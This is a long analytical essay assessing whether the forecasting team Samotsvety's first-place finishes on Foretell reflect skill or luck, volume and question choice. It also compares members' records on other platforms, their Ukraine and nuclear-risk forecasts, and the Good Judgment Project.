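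A single outcome could still have changed Lifland's total a great deal. Suppose the median forecast on Chen had been 60% throughout and Lifland's had been 38%. With Chen left off the committee, Lifland's relative score would have been −0.43, close to his actual score on that question. If Chen had won a seat, the same forecasts would have scored +0.45, and Lifland's total for the twenty questions would have been about −0.56 instead of −1.43. The question on Hu depended on the same closed-door decisions, so the top four questions amount to roughly three separate tests.

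The other founders' scores are also concentrated in a few questions, though less so. Sempere got 69% of his 2021 total from six of his 35 questions, and the one about Hu's seat contributed the most, at −0.333. In 2020, he got 60% of his total from two of his 18 questions, one about Microsoft and TikTok and the other about whether anyone would publish private messages from that summer's Twitter hack.

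### Shared gains and shared errors

All three founders have scores on 25 of the 80 questions. The table lists some of these and two questions that Yagudin's pages do not include.

| Question | Lifland | Sempere | Yagudin |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B visas for five big technology companies, fiscal 2021 | +0.034 | +0.082 | +0.090 |
| H-1B visas for the same companies, fiscal 2022 | +0.161 | +0.054 | +0.103 |
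| Software job postings that allow remote work, summer 2020 | +0.146 | +0.024 | +0.077 |
| US trade with China in 2022 | −0.097 | −0.105 | −0.073 |
| Americans' unfavourable view of China, 2022 | −0.263 | −0.130 | −0.162 |
| NVIDIA acquires Arm | −0.188 | −0.057 | −0.195 |
| US trade with China in 2021 | −0.268 | −0.140 | – |
| Hu Chunhua's committee seat | −0.195 | −0.333 | – |

On 18 of the 25 shared questions, the founders either all beat the crowd or all lost to it. If each had kept his own success rate but their results had been independent, this would have happened on about 12 questions. They all lost to the crowd on three questions, the one on remote work and both on H-1B visas for skilled workers.

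Their weekly meetings are one likely reason for the overlap. Some scores are very close, such as Sempere's −0.1497 and Yagudin's −0.1498 on the Twitter hack. Another reason is that any attentive forecaster gains when the crowd's median is far off, whether or not they have talked to the others. The founders also disagreed at times. Lifland did worse than the crowd on the number of AI papers in late 2021, while both of his teammates beat it, and his gain on Chen was eight times Sempere's.

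Averaging the founders' forecasts would have done little to reduce the errors they shared, because averaging only cancels errors in different directions. On the two H-1B questions, a team score that averaged the three members would have been 0.069 and 0.106 worse than the crowd's.

They may also have shared some of the crowd's errors, which relative scores don't show. The operators called the forecast of the Department of Defense's spending on AI research contracts in the second half of 2020 the crowd's "biggest miss to date". The crowd's mean forecast was $441 million, and the actual figure was $302.8 million. RAND Forecasting Initiative lists scores on that question of −0.003 for Lifland and −0.002 for Sempere, so either they were about as wrong as everyone else or they forecast for only a few days. Yagudin did somewhat better, with −0.040.

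## How much of the winning margin reflects skill?

The founders were very probably better forecasters than the platform's typical user. The size of their team's lead is harder to credit to skill, because much of it seems to come from answering many questions, keeping forecasts up to date and having three active members. Luck also puts teams in first place more often than most people expect.

### Luck in a single contest

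A single outcome is weak evidence of who forecasts well. In *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), six people forecast a football match. The one who gives Brazil a 100% chance of winning gets the best score when Brazil wins, but would have got the worst possible score if Brazil had drawn.

More questions help separate skill from luck, but slowly. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) simulates a contest with 100 yes/no questions, ten at each true probability of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. Each contestant has a typical error. Someone with an error of 10 percentage points gives a forecast that is randomly either 10 points too high or 10 points too low on each question. The score is the one-square version of the Brier score, added up over all the questions.

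A contestant who always states the true probability scores 16.75 on average, because the outcomes still depend on chance. An error of 10 percentage points adds 100 × 0.10² = 1 to the expected total, and an error of 15 adds 2.25. These two contestants' expected totals, about 18 and 19, differ by only 1.25, so luck often reverses their order, and the more accurate one wins about 75% of the time. When the errors are 10 percentage points apart, the better forecaster wins about 90% of the time.

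The founders each answered fewer questions, roughly 40 in the 2021 season. For 40 questions, the same model gives about 67% and 80%, because the skill gap grows in proportion to the number of questions and the noise grows only with its square root.

Those odds are for two people. Aldous also simulated the contest with 300 people whose errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 points. The most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won. This happens because the best forecasters all state nearly the same probabilities and so get nearly the same score, as if there were only one of them. Less accurate forecasters' probabilities scatter around the true values, and in a large field a few will by chance err toward the actual outcomes and score better.

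Aldous illustrates this with events that are all 50% likely. A perfect forecaster scores exactly 25. Someone who randomly says 40% or 60% scores 26 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1, so they beat the perfect forecaster around 15% of the time. Someone who says 30% or 70% averages 29, with a standard deviation of 1.83. Among 300 such people a few will be very lucky, so Aldous expects the winning score to be around 23.

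One first place in a large field is therefore weak evidence that the winner is the best forecaster. How weak depends on how accurate the top contestants are. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, by adding up to 15 points to every error, better forecasters won more often than worse ones, though he still found wins less concentrated at the top than one might guess. Foretell was probably closer to that version of the contest. Its crowd was badly wrong about Chinese politics and US trade, and the founders were wrong about H-1B visas, so nobody was reliably close to the true probabilities.

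Aldous also assumes that contestants make independent errors, which he calls unrealistic, since people who read the same news tend to be wrong in the same direction. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) describes the model's assumptions as "not readily verifiable". But the general lesson doesn't depend on his model. *Building an NCAA mens basketball predictive model and quantifying its success* (2014) simulated a contest in which entrants gave probabilities for college basketball games. An entrant who knew the true probability of every game would have won only 12–15% of the time.

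### Winning more than once

Samotsvety claims three first places, which is much harder to do by luck than winning once. If k teams are equally good and equally active, a particular team finishes first three times in a row with probability (1/k)³, or 1 in 1,000 with ten teams.

That figure overstates the evidence, because people noticed Samotsvety only because it won. A fairer figure is the chance that some team would win every season, which is k times higher. The third win, for 2022, is also doubtful.

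| Number of teams | A particular team wins three seasons | Some team wins three seasons | Some team wins two seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 5 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 20 |

With two solid wins and perhaps ten teams, pure luck would produce a repeat winner one time in ten, which isn't negligible.

The individual results are better evidence against pure luck. After finishing 5th, 6th and 7th in 2020, the founders finished 1st, 2nd and 5th of 397 in 2021. If their results were independent, a random ranking would put all three in the top five about one time in a million. They compared notes every week, so their results were not fully independent. Even if the three are counted as one forecaster, the chance of a top-five finish would be 5 in 397, or about 1 in 80.

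Repeated wins don't rule out greater activity or easy opposition as the explanation, because a team that answers twice as many questions as its rivals, or whose rivals are mostly idle, keeps that advantage from one season to the next. Winning repeatedly may even be a sign of such advantages. An entrant with perfect knowledge in the basketball contest would have won twice in a row only about once in 64 attempts. A team that wins its first two contests may be facing a much smaller field, or a scoring rule that rewards something besides accuracy.

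### Answering more questions, and choosing them

Season totals favor forecasters who answer more questions, so a simple correction is to divide each total by the number of questions answered. Complete figures are available for Sempere and Yagudin.

| Forecaster | Season | Questions scored | Season total | Average per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere | 2020 | 18 | −0.757 | −0.042 |
| Sempere | 2021 | 35 | −1.669 | −0.048 |
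| Yagudin | 2020 | 15 | −0.587 | −0.039 |
| Yagudin | 2021 | 45 | −1.527 | −0.034 |

Both totals more than doubled in 2021, but the averages hardly changed. Almost all of the improvement came from answering more questions. If Sempere had answered 18 questions again at his 2021 average, his total would have been −0.86 instead of −1.67.

The table also shows that each founder beat the crowd by nearly the same amount per question in two separate seasons, as we would expect if their ability were lasting. For scale, a forecaster would gain 0.045 on a yes/no question if their typical error were 13 percentage points and the crowd's were 20.

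Average scores adjust for how many questions a forecaster answered, but not for which ones they chose. Because a skipped question scored zero, a forecaster lost nothing by leaving out questions on which they had no edge. A developer at Cultivate Labs who posts on the EA Forum as BenRoesch said this was intentional, since it encourages people to forecast where they think they can improve on the crowd. He accepted that the rule created some bad incentives in edge cases and mentioned an example of Sempere's. Sempere also co-wrote *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), which discusses how forecasters who maximise their relative scores can make the platform less accurate, so the team understood the scoring rule well.

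The founders chose which questions to answer. They are known to have answered 80 between them, and Sempere has scores on 53 of those, so he skipped at least 27 that a teammate answered. Lifland has written that his margin on Good Judgment Open is "a bit inflated" because he sometimes picked questions on which the community looked very wrong, after tips from other forecasters. Some of this probably happened on Foretell too.

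Noticing that a crowd is wrong takes judgment, so some of the advantage the founders gained by choosing their questions reflects skill. But that skill is narrower than their scores suggest. A forecaster who beats the median on 40 chosen questions might do no better than the median on 40 assigned by someone else.

### Keeping forecasts up to date

INFER told its users that the most accurate forecasters tend to update more often than average. The Good Judgment Project's researchers found in their first year that people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate.

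Most people on Foretell didn't update their forecasts. A list of 28 open questions that Sempere saved in early 2021 gives the number of forecasts and forecasters for each. The totals are 2,370 forecasts and about 1,900 participants, counting a person once for every question they answered, so at least 76% of those participants had made only one forecast. Some of the questions were new, but the share was still at least 58% on the four that were probably the oldest, judging by their numbering.

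The median that the founders had to beat thus included many stale forecasts. In the earlier 100-day example, the attentive forecaster gained about 0.07 from updating alone, more than either Sempere's or Yagudin's average gain per question. If they had gained that much from updating on a little over half of their questions and matched the crowd on the rest, updating would account for their whole advantage.

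An inactive crowd probably doesn't account for all of the winning margin. Lifland made his largest known gain on the question about Chen Min'er, where the crowd was fairly active, with about seven forecasts per person.

### Three people forecasting together

Averaging forecasts cancels some of their errors. If three forecasters have the same typical error σ, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the squared error of their average is σ²(1 + 2ρ)/3. Independent errors (ρ = 0) cut it to a third, and identical errors (ρ = 1) leave it unchanged. The founders' errors overlapped a lot, so suppose ρ is 0.5 and σ is 15 points. Averaging then reduces the typical error to about 12 points, which improves the score by 0.015 per yes/no question, or 0.6 over 40 questions. That would be a quarter of the team's 2021 lead.

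The team did better than pooling alone would suggest. Counting only Lifland's known scores, the founders' individual totals for 2021 average around −1.8, compared with −3.259 for the team. The difference of about 1.4 is equal to 60% of the team's lead over the second-best team. Lifland's missing scores could change these numbers, but probably not by much.

The rest of the difference most likely comes from the team dividing up the questions. Only 25 of the three founders' 80 known questions have scores from all three. If the software scored teams question by question, the team earned points on every question that at least one member had answered. Three people can cover much more of a season than one. Rival teams could have done the same, but only if their members were equally willing.

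### How strong was the opposition?

Neither Samotsvety's *Team achievements* nor INFER's guidance gives the number of teams. Any user could set up a team by submitting a name and a list of usernames, which an administrator would review within 24 hours, so there may have been many teams that did little forecasting. At least three teams had scores in 2021: Samotsvety, the runner-up and the Pro Forecasters.

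The runner-up's total of −0.062 for the 2020 season suggests that Samotsvety had little competition. One person on a later INFER leaderboard did better than that with a single question, so one good question would have been enough for second place in Foretell's first team contest. The other teams either barely took part or were no better than the median user, so the 2020 lead of 0.850 is mainly the gap between Samotsvety and the crowd.

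The crowd wasn't a very demanding benchmark. The developer wrote that "getting people to forecast at all" was a much bigger problem than any flaw in how people chose questions. He also reported that Cultivate Labs had improved the crowd's Brier score simply by moving forecasts below 50% closer to 0% and forecasts above 50% closer to 100%. A forecaster who is just a bit bolder than the crowd may therefore beat it too.

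Very bad forecasters have little effect on the winning margin. There were many of them in 2021, when a user with a total of +1.317 came 328th of 397, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, so 69 people did even worse. But the benchmark is the median, which a minority of terrible forecasts hardly moves. Moving it would take many bad accounts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* describes how one person could do this by opening many puppet accounts and forecasting badly with them, but there is no sign that anyone did so on Foretell.

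The competition was tougher in 2021. Lifland counts about 50 Pro Forecasters that season, and he says some superforecasters also used the platform and none of them finished above the founders. One of the pros, Chinmay Ingalagavi, finished in the top 25 in both 2021 and 2022 and later joined Samotsvety. Still, the Pro Forecasters' team score of −0.267 is hard to interpret. If the software averaged about 50 people's scores on each question, the team score reflects how a typical pro did and is weak evidence of how good the best ones were. It would also be odd to compare that average with the score of three friends who met every Sunday.

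### Does forecasting skill last?

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) treats skill as consistently doing better than others across many questions, because luck matters less over many questions. The best evidence for such skill comes from the Good Judgment Project, which ran for several years and could check whether one year's top forecasters did well the next year.

Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the project, and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the correlation between a forecaster's accuracy in one year and the next was about 0.65. At that correlation, someone two standard deviations better than average in one year would be expected to be about 1.3 standard deviations better in the next. About 30% of superforecasters dropped out of the top 2% each year.

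In a passage that Aldous quotes, the project's researchers make a stronger claim about superforecasters as a group, saying that they kept up their accuracy for two years in a row, "defying expectations of regression toward the mean". Both findings can be true, since individuals can drop out of the top 2% while the group's average holds up. However, the project put its best forecasters together in elite teams, and working together probably made them better, so some of the persistence may come from the teams. Aldous adds that the project's designers implicitly treated a good tournament result as strong evidence of ability, an assumption he thinks deserves scrutiny.

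Given a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, Samotsvety's founders were likely to stay well above average in 2021, but not certain to place near the top. They moved up, but the per-question averages for Sempere and Yagudin suggest that they did so by answering more questions at about the same accuracy.

### What would separate skill from volume

A direct test would compare Samotsvety with the second-best team only on questions both answered, on days when both had a forecast standing. It would average the per-question differences in Brier score and calculate a confidence interval, a range of averages that fits the data. It would count questions that depend on the same event, like those on the Chinese Communist Party's leadership, as a group. This would remove differences in how much each team forecast and most differences in what they chose to forecast, and it would show whether luck could explain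 the remaining gap.

Other forecasters have published parts of this kind of analysis. The blog Entropic Thoughts compared average scores in a forecasting cup. Since simple averages favour people who got lucky on a few questions and then stopped, it included only the 58 participants who had answered at least 35% of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* compares head-to-head scores for a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI bots. The bots trailed by 8.9 points in the last quarter of 2024 (95% interval −18.8 to +1), so there may have been no real difference. They trailed by 20.0 points in the second quarter of 2025 (interval −28.6 to −11.4), which is much stronger evidence of a real difference.

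Nobody appears to have published an analysis of how much of Samotsvety's winning margin reflects skill. The group reports total scores, rankings and rival teams' scores, but not average scores on questions the teams had in common or any measure of uncertainty. To do the analysis, an outsider would need to know which team came second and how it scored on each question.

The public scores allow a rougher test of Lifland against the crowd. The twenty newest scores in his 2021-season list from the RAND Forecasting Initiative average −0.072 with a standard deviation of 0.138, which gives a standard error of 0.031 and a 95% interval from about −0.136 to −0.007. Lifland was therefore probably better than the median forecaster on these questions, but his true advantage could be anything from tiny to nearly twice the observed average. Without the question on Chen Min'er, the interval runs from −0.107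 to +0.002, which just includes zero.

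## How did the team's forecasters do on other platforms and in public forecasts?

If the founders won on Foretell through lasting skill, Samotsvety's members should also do well on sites with other questions and competitors, and they mostly have. All twelve members who report a Good Judgment Open score beat the median there, and the group outscored about 98% of entrants in a large public contest for 2023. We can learn less from its best-known public forecasts, because one was about a single invasion and the others estimated the chances of a nuclear attack, which did not happen.

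### Good Judgment Open

Good Judgment Open shows each person's average Brier score next to the median score on the same questions. Samotsvety divides the person's score by the median, so a lower ratio is better. The figures below come from Samotsvety, which last updated most of them in May 2023, and the last column adds the difference between the two scores.

| Member | Brier score | Median | Ratio | Difference |
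|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Mann | 0.156 | 0.246 | 0.63 | 0.090 |
| Tolga Bilge | 0.164 | 0.254 | 0.65 | 0.090 |
| Misha Yagudin | 0.185 | 0.275 | 0.67 | 0.090 |
| Nuño Sempere | 0.206 | 0.290 | 0.71 | 0.084 |
| Gregory Lewis | 0.226 | 0.313 | 0.72 | 0.087 |
| Jared Leibowich | 0.220 | 0.303 | 0.73 | 0.083 |
| Sam Glover | 0.228 | 0.309 | 0.74 | 0.081 |
| Vidur Kapur | 0.276 | 0.372 | 0.74 | 0.096 |
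| Eli Lifland | 0.230 | 0.301 | 0.76 | 0.071 |
| Greg Justice | 0.191 | 0.251 | 0.76 | 0.060 |
| Juan Cambeiro | 0.250 | 0.317 | 0.79 | 0.067 |
| @belikewater | 0.208 | 0.253 | 0.82 | 0.045 |

The ratio is a poor way to rank these people. Kapur beat the median by more than anyone else, but seven members have a better ratio because he answered the hardest questions. As with the team scores, the unavoidable uncertainty in the questions doesn't cancel out of a ratio. For example, a forecaster's own errors might add 0.05 to their score, while the crowd's errors add 0.13 to its score. On fairly predictable questions, where chance adds 0.10 to both scores, the ratio is 0.15 ÷ 0.23 = 0.65. Where chance adds 0.25, it is 0.30 ÷ 0.38 = 0.79. The forecaster is equally good in both cases, but the difference between the two ratios is most of the range in the table.

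The difference between the two scores avoids that problem, but it still depends on which questions people choose, as Lifland has admitted about his own margin. A forecaster might match the crowd on ordinary questions and gain 0.30 on each question where the crowd has made an obvious mistake. If 5% of the site's questions are like that, answering all of them would give an average gain of 0.015. If friends point out the mistakes and a quarter of the forecaster's answers are on such questions, the average rises to 0.075, slightly more than Lifland's whole margin. Lifland thinks the effect on his own score was small, and he answered 139 questions, so 0.075 is an upper limit on what tips could have added to his score rather than an estimate.

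Keeping forecasts up to date matters here too. According to Glover's entry, his ratio has risen a lot since he stopped being active in late 2021, presumably because nobody was updating his old forecasts.

Sempere and Yagudin beat the median by about twice as much on Good Judgment Open as they did per question on Foretell. This is probably partly because Foretell's relative score shrank when someone forecast for only some of a question's days, while the ordinary Brier score doesn't shrink in that case.

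Some members also did well in the site's contests. Leibowich finished first of 7,000 in its "In the News 2021" challenge and was first of 3,000 in the 2022 edition when he last updated that entry. Many participants probably made only a few forecasts, but leading two large fields in a row is hard to do by luck. Cambeiro came second in the 2020 edition and first in a challenge on that year's US election.

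### Lifland on Metaculus

Lifland has published more about his own results than the other members have. In mid-2022 he ranked 9th on Metaculus's overall leaderboard, which he attributed to having forecast on nearly every question for about a year. Because the rank depends heavily on effort, comparing him with the community forecast, which combines everyone's answers, is a better measure of his accuracy. His forecasts at the time questions closed were about as accurate as the community's.

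Matching a combined forecast is a good result, but Metaculus makes it easier by normally showing forecasters the community's number before they enter their own.

Lifland's yes/no forecasts were well calibrated. Nearly all the events he called almost certain happened, and nearly all those he called almost impossible did not. He did worse on numerical questions, where forecasters spread their probability over a range of values. About one time in twenty, the true value should land among the 5% of outcomes that the forecaster thought least likely. For Lifland, this happened noticeably more often, because he gave too little probability to extreme values.

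He had both successes and failures on COVID-19. He won a Metaculus tournament on vaccines and the first of two "lightning round" contests, and came 12th in the second. But he repeatedly underestimated later waves, especially after most Americans had been vaccinated or infected. When Metaculus asked when the US would pass a million COVID deaths, he put his forecast as late as the site allowed and lost 212 points. He blames a naive model of herd immunity that left out reinfection and more transmissible variants, and he thinks he should have studied earlier pandemics.

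Lifland also traded on Manifold, a play-money market, where he turned 1,000 units into 8,420 and ranked 13th by profit. Some of his largest profits came from moving basketball markets into line with real bookmakers' odds, which takes alertness but almost no forecasting.

### The Astral Codex Ten contests

Scott Alexander, whose praise is on Samotsvety's home page, runs a yearly forecasting contest on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In the 2022 contest, 508 people gave probabilities on 71 yes/no questions. The results in Astral Codex Ten (2023) include no entry from Samotsvety, and none of the named prizewinners is on the group's list of members. Some entrants used pseudonyms, so a member may still have taken part.

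Samotsvety submitted forecasts for 2023, when Alexander asked 50 questions. About 3,300 people answered without seeing anyone else's forecasts, with a limit of five minutes per question. Another round, with 460 entries, let people read those answers and do as much research as they liked. The percentiles below come from Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024).

| Forecast | Percentile among entrants |
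|---|---|
| Metaculus | 99.5 |
| Samotsvety | 98 |
| Average of all superforecasters who entered | between 95 and 98 |
| Average of all participants | 95 |
| Manifold | 89 |
| Top 2022 entrants who entered again (five people) | 88 on average |
| Median superforecaster | 70 |

Alexander didn't give Samotsvety's rank, but the 98th percentile in a field of 3,300 is around 65th place. He noted two caveats. First, one member made the forecasts and checked them with the others, who didn't object, so this was hardly a team effort. Alexander thanked Mann by name alongside the group, which suggests that Mann was that member. Second, the group couldn't enter the contest for legal reasons. It sent its answers later, and Alexander trusted that the forecaster had made them in January, when the other contestants made theirs.

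The comparison that shows the group ahead of the superforecasters is not like-for-like either, because many of the superforecasters had the five-minute limit and Alexander doesn't report how long the Samotsvety forecaster spent.

The row for returning 2022 entrants shows how much one year's result depends on luck. These five people had been among the top 15 of 508, then fell to an average of about 395th. Alexander concluded that most winners have roughly 90th-percentile skill plus luck. He also thought Metaculus would probably beat Samotsvety most of the time. Samotsvety's result is consistent with a very good forecaster having an ordinary year or a good one having a lucky year.

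### The invasion of Ukraine

A few weeks before Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Lifland wrote on Twitter that superforecasters were too confident it wouldn't happen. He later recalled that they had given 84% to no invasion, and he gave his own figure as 55%. He didn't specify the outcome, but the figure most naturally means 55% for no invasion, and so 45% for invasion. He also said Metaculus was at a similar figure, which supports this reading. Metaculus gave invasion 44% on 31 January and 49% on 2 February, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* (2022).

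Because the invasion happened, Lifland's 45% scores 0.61 on the Brier scale, where lower is better, and the superforecasters' 16% scores a much worse 1.41. A forecast of 50% would have beaten both. Metaculus had almost the same number as Lifland, so he succeeded by siding with one well-known crowd over another. Others gave higher probabilities, including the commentator Richard Hanania, who gave 65% on 2 February and 95% just before the war.

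Lifland used this case and one about the Delta wave of COVID-19 to argue that Samotsvety is better than the superforecasters. A reader objected that anyone can find examples where a group was obviously wrong, and that a fair test would choose the questions beforehand. Lifland agreed that would be better. He said he had looked at the superforecasters' public forecasts on perhaps 25 to 50 days over several years, when the page showed only about five forecasts at a time.

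His score on INFER is better evidence, because it covers the whole time the question was open. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) defined an invasion as at least 50,000 Russian troops entering Ukraine, not counting Crimea. The question opened on 10 December 2021 and drew 174 forecasters, whose final combined forecast was 89%. The RAND Forecasting Initiative lists Lifland's score as −0.130, which puts him slightly ahead of the crowd. He would have earned about that score by staying six percentage points above the median throughout, for example at 46% when the median was 40%.

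Samotsvety made money on the war as well. In September 2022 it ranked fourth on Insight Prediction, a new real-money market, and it openly attributes the rank to one large bet on the invasion. The market was easy to beat. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) reports that it handled nearly $400,000 in trades on the invasion question and that its founder later apologised for its relatively inaccurate prices. A rank earned with one bet also depends as much on the size of the stake as on the forecast. Ryan Kupyn, the data scientist who won Alexander's 2022 contest, also relied on the invasion. He thought people were underrating the chance of it, so he chose bold answers on inflation and share prices to match. He said he would probably have finished well below average if Russia had not invaded.

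Many people failed to predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* reviews the experts' published arguments and finds that they mostly thought an invasion unlikely because it would obviously hurt Russia. They gave too little weight to the regime's growing appetite for risk and its poor information. A Samotsvety forecaster, who was explaining a nuclear forecast and didn't want to make the same mistake again, similarly said that superforecasters had relied too much on base rates and underestimated Putin's willingness to gamble.

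### The nuclear forecasts

On 10 March 2022, two weeks into the war in Ukraine, Samotsvety (2022) estimated that someone who stayed in London for the next month had a 24 in a million chance of being killed by a nuclear explosion. That is equivalent to losing about ten hours of expected life, and the forecasters did not advise people to leave. Five of the eight forecasters were members of Samotsvety at the time, and two of the others joined later.

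The most detailed criticism came from Scoblic, a nuclear strategy specialist at the think tank New America. In *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast* (2022), he went through the group's forecast step by step and replaced its numbers with his own.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia exchange nuclear fire within a month, killing at least one person | 0.067% | 0.10% |
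| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| If so, an informed resident hasn't escaped | 25% | 70% |
| Share of people killed in central London | 78% | 78% |
| Chance of death from staying a month | 0.0024% | 0.037% |

Scoblic's final estimate is about fifteen times higher. The two sides nearly agreed on the chance of a nuclear exchange, so almost all the difference comes from the second and third steps, which cover what would happen after one.

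Scoblic's main objection was that the group had taken a side in a dispute over whether anyone can control nuclear escalation, which strategists have argued about since the early Cold War with almost no data. Giving London an 18% chance of being hit in a nuclear war between NATO and Russia means being 82% confident that the war would stop short of it. Scoblic also challenged the group's reason for starting from a low baseline, which was that governments had found new ways to de-escalate since the Cold War. The hotline the group cited dates from 1963, and most US–Russian arms control agreements had collapsed since the Cold War ended. James Acton, another nuclear specialist whom Scoblic quotes, doubted that anyone could estimate even the order of magnitude.

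Yagudin and Sempere replied that readers following the news could leave London early, which would lower Scoblic's estimate by a factor of about three. They also said that he had started from too high a baseline, which came from Luisa Rodríguez's collection of earlier estimates of a US–Russian nuclear exchange. The simple average of those estimates is 0.38% a year, but the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to a few high estimates, is 0.13%. Scoblic accepted that this would lower his number a little.

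On escalation, Yagudin and Sempere argued that a question's difficulty is no reason to answer near 50%. If a nuclear conflict could end in four ways and we knew nothing else, we would give each 25%. Scoblic replied that the result depends on how the outcomes are listed, since listing many kinds of containment makes a strike on London look unlikely from the start. He's right, but his own suggestion of 50% as a reasonable starting point also depends on how the outcomes are listed.

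The group's March estimate depended heavily on how it combined its members' forecasts. It dropped the highest and lowest forecasts before combining the rest, which gave 24 in a million. Including those two lowers the estimate to 3.1 in a million, because one person's forecast was extremely low.

By October, Ukraine was retaking territory and Putin was threatening to defend the regions he had annexed. Samotsvety (2022) now gave a 5.3% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month, and 16% within a year. The seven forecasters' one-year numbers were 0.5%, 11%, 11%, 11%, 20%, 38% and 42%. They differ so much that the headline number depends partly on the formula used to combine them. The group's method, which again dropped the extremes, gives 16%, and the same formula with all seven gives 12%. The median is 11% and the simple average is 19%.

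The smaller probabilities were even rougher. Multiplying the group's probabilities for each step gave London a 0.02% chance of being hit, but the forecasters' direct estimate for October alone was 0.066%. The direct estimate should have been lower, because the steps allowed more time for the war to escalate. Sempere thought a threefold difference was fairly normal for probabilities below 1%.

Samotsvety was also unsure what its change of mind meant. A former senior US official had told Sempere that there was a 20% chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon by the end of the year. Sempere had thought that too high, and now regretted not giving it more weight. He suspected that the March forecast had left too little room for surprises. Some other members pointed out that the forecast had covered only one month, and others thought that events had simply taken one of the worse paths.

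Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine in the year that followed, but this is very weak evidence about whether the forecast was accurate. Suppose someone thought the true chance was equally likely to be 16% or 1%. A year without nuclear use had an 84% chance in the first case and a 99% chance in the second, so that person should afterwards consider 1% only slightly more likely than 16%, by 54% to 46%. If 17 separate events each had a 16% chance, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them happened. The March forecast is even harder to test, because an uneventful month was very likely whether the true chance was 0.067% or ten times that.

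In October, Metaculus's forecast was lower than Samotsvety's, with a 12% chance that a nuclear detonation other than a test would kill someone before 2024. The questions differ, but if we score both as forecasts of something that didn't happen, Metaculus gets 0.029 and Samotsvety gets 0.051. The gap is too small to tell whose judgment was better.

A commenter suggested that the March estimate might be too low by a factor of 10 to 100, and the group offered to stake $15,000 against $1,000 that a factor of 100 was wrong. The sceptic would get the money first and repay it with interest if there was no nuclear war. The bet would have done little to show which estimate was better, because another month without nuclear war was likely under either one. In *Ukraine Post #8*, Zvi, a blogger who made his own nuclear estimate, considered bets and scoring rules essentially useless here and thought people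 could only go back and judge the reasoning.

A clear miss on an ordinary question can be more informative. In a post-mortem published by Samotsvety, a forecaster reviews their 81% forecast that the US Supreme Court would reject a legal theory about state election rules but still overturn a North Carolina court's ruling. The justices rejected the theory and upheld the ruling. Someone who had been evenly split between trusting that forecast and treating the ruling's fate as a coin flip should now put at most 28% on the forecast. The forecaster blamed the miss on a badly chosen base rate and other errors rather than bad luck.

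## How do the records of comparable teams look?

The Good Judgment Project's record is much better documented than Samotsvety's, because a government agency set the questions, required every competing team to answer them and calculated the scores. The paid forecasters on RAND's platform and on Metaculus, and the superforecasters who now serve as the human benchmark for AI systems, have thinner records. The table compares them.

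| Team | Who did the scoring | Questions | Opponents | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, 2011–2015 | The US agency that ran the tournament | Nearly 500 | Other research teams, a control group, prediction markets | Published margins and the forecasts themselves |
| Samotsvety's founders on Foretell, 2020–2021 | The platform | At least 80 between them | Other volunteers | Individual scores, but team scores only through the group |
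| RAND's Pro Forecasters, 2024 | The platform, which also paid them | Up to 124 | The platform's crowd | A chart of their running total |
| Metaculus's Pro Forecasters, 2024–2026 | Metaculus, which also picked them | 99 in spring 2026 | Teams of AI systems | Average scores with margins of error, data and code |
| Superforecasters on ForecastBench, 2024 | The Forecasting Research Institute | 200 | The general public and AI systems | Forecasts, outcomes and code |

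### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services, ran its tournament from September 2011 to June 2015. Tetlock and Gardner describe the design in *Superforecasting*. Five competing research teams each had to submit forecasts on the open questions by 9 a.m. Eastern time every day. IARPA asked nearly 500 questions about world affairs, and most of the forecasts looked between a month and a year ahead. Because the teams faced the same questions on the same days, none could gain an advantage by answering more questions or choosing its questions, as teams on Foretell could.

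IARPA wanted teams to beat the average forecast of a control group by 20% in the first year and by 50% in the fourth. The Good Judgment Project beat it by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The project also beat the rival university teams by 30% to 70%, and IARPA dropped those teams after two years.

Those margins come from a large research project with thousands of volunteers. An algorithm combined their forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records and pushing the result closer to 0% or 100%. Samotsvety is more like the project's small teams, which each had about a dozen superforecasters.

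The project compared volunteers who worked alone, in teams, or as traders in prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability. Tetlock and Gardner report that ordinary teams beat the average of the crowd by about 10%, markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and superforecaster teams beat markets by 15% to 30%. If each figure is a reduction in the Brier score, superforecaster teams scored roughly 40% to 50% lower than the crowd average. The markets were small and the traders were volunteers, so beating them is less impressive than beating an exchange with a lot of money at stake.

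Percentages like these share some of the problems of "twice as good", because they depend on how predictable the questions were. But the groups answered the same questions, so their ranking is much more reliable than the exact sizes of the gaps.

The project also rightly picked superforecasters on one year's scores and then measured them on the next year's questions, where most of their advantage lasted. The enlarged Samotsvety's closest equivalent is its result in the 2023 Astral Codex Ten contest.

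Superforecasters were also accurate further ahead than other volunteers. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well at 300 days as regular forecasters could at 60. That is a large advantage, though 300 days is less than a year.

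Tetlock led the project, so he is not a neutral source on the size of its margins. But IARPA did the scoring and had no reason to favor one of its five contractors. The project also later put its forecasts online, where anyone can recalculate the results.

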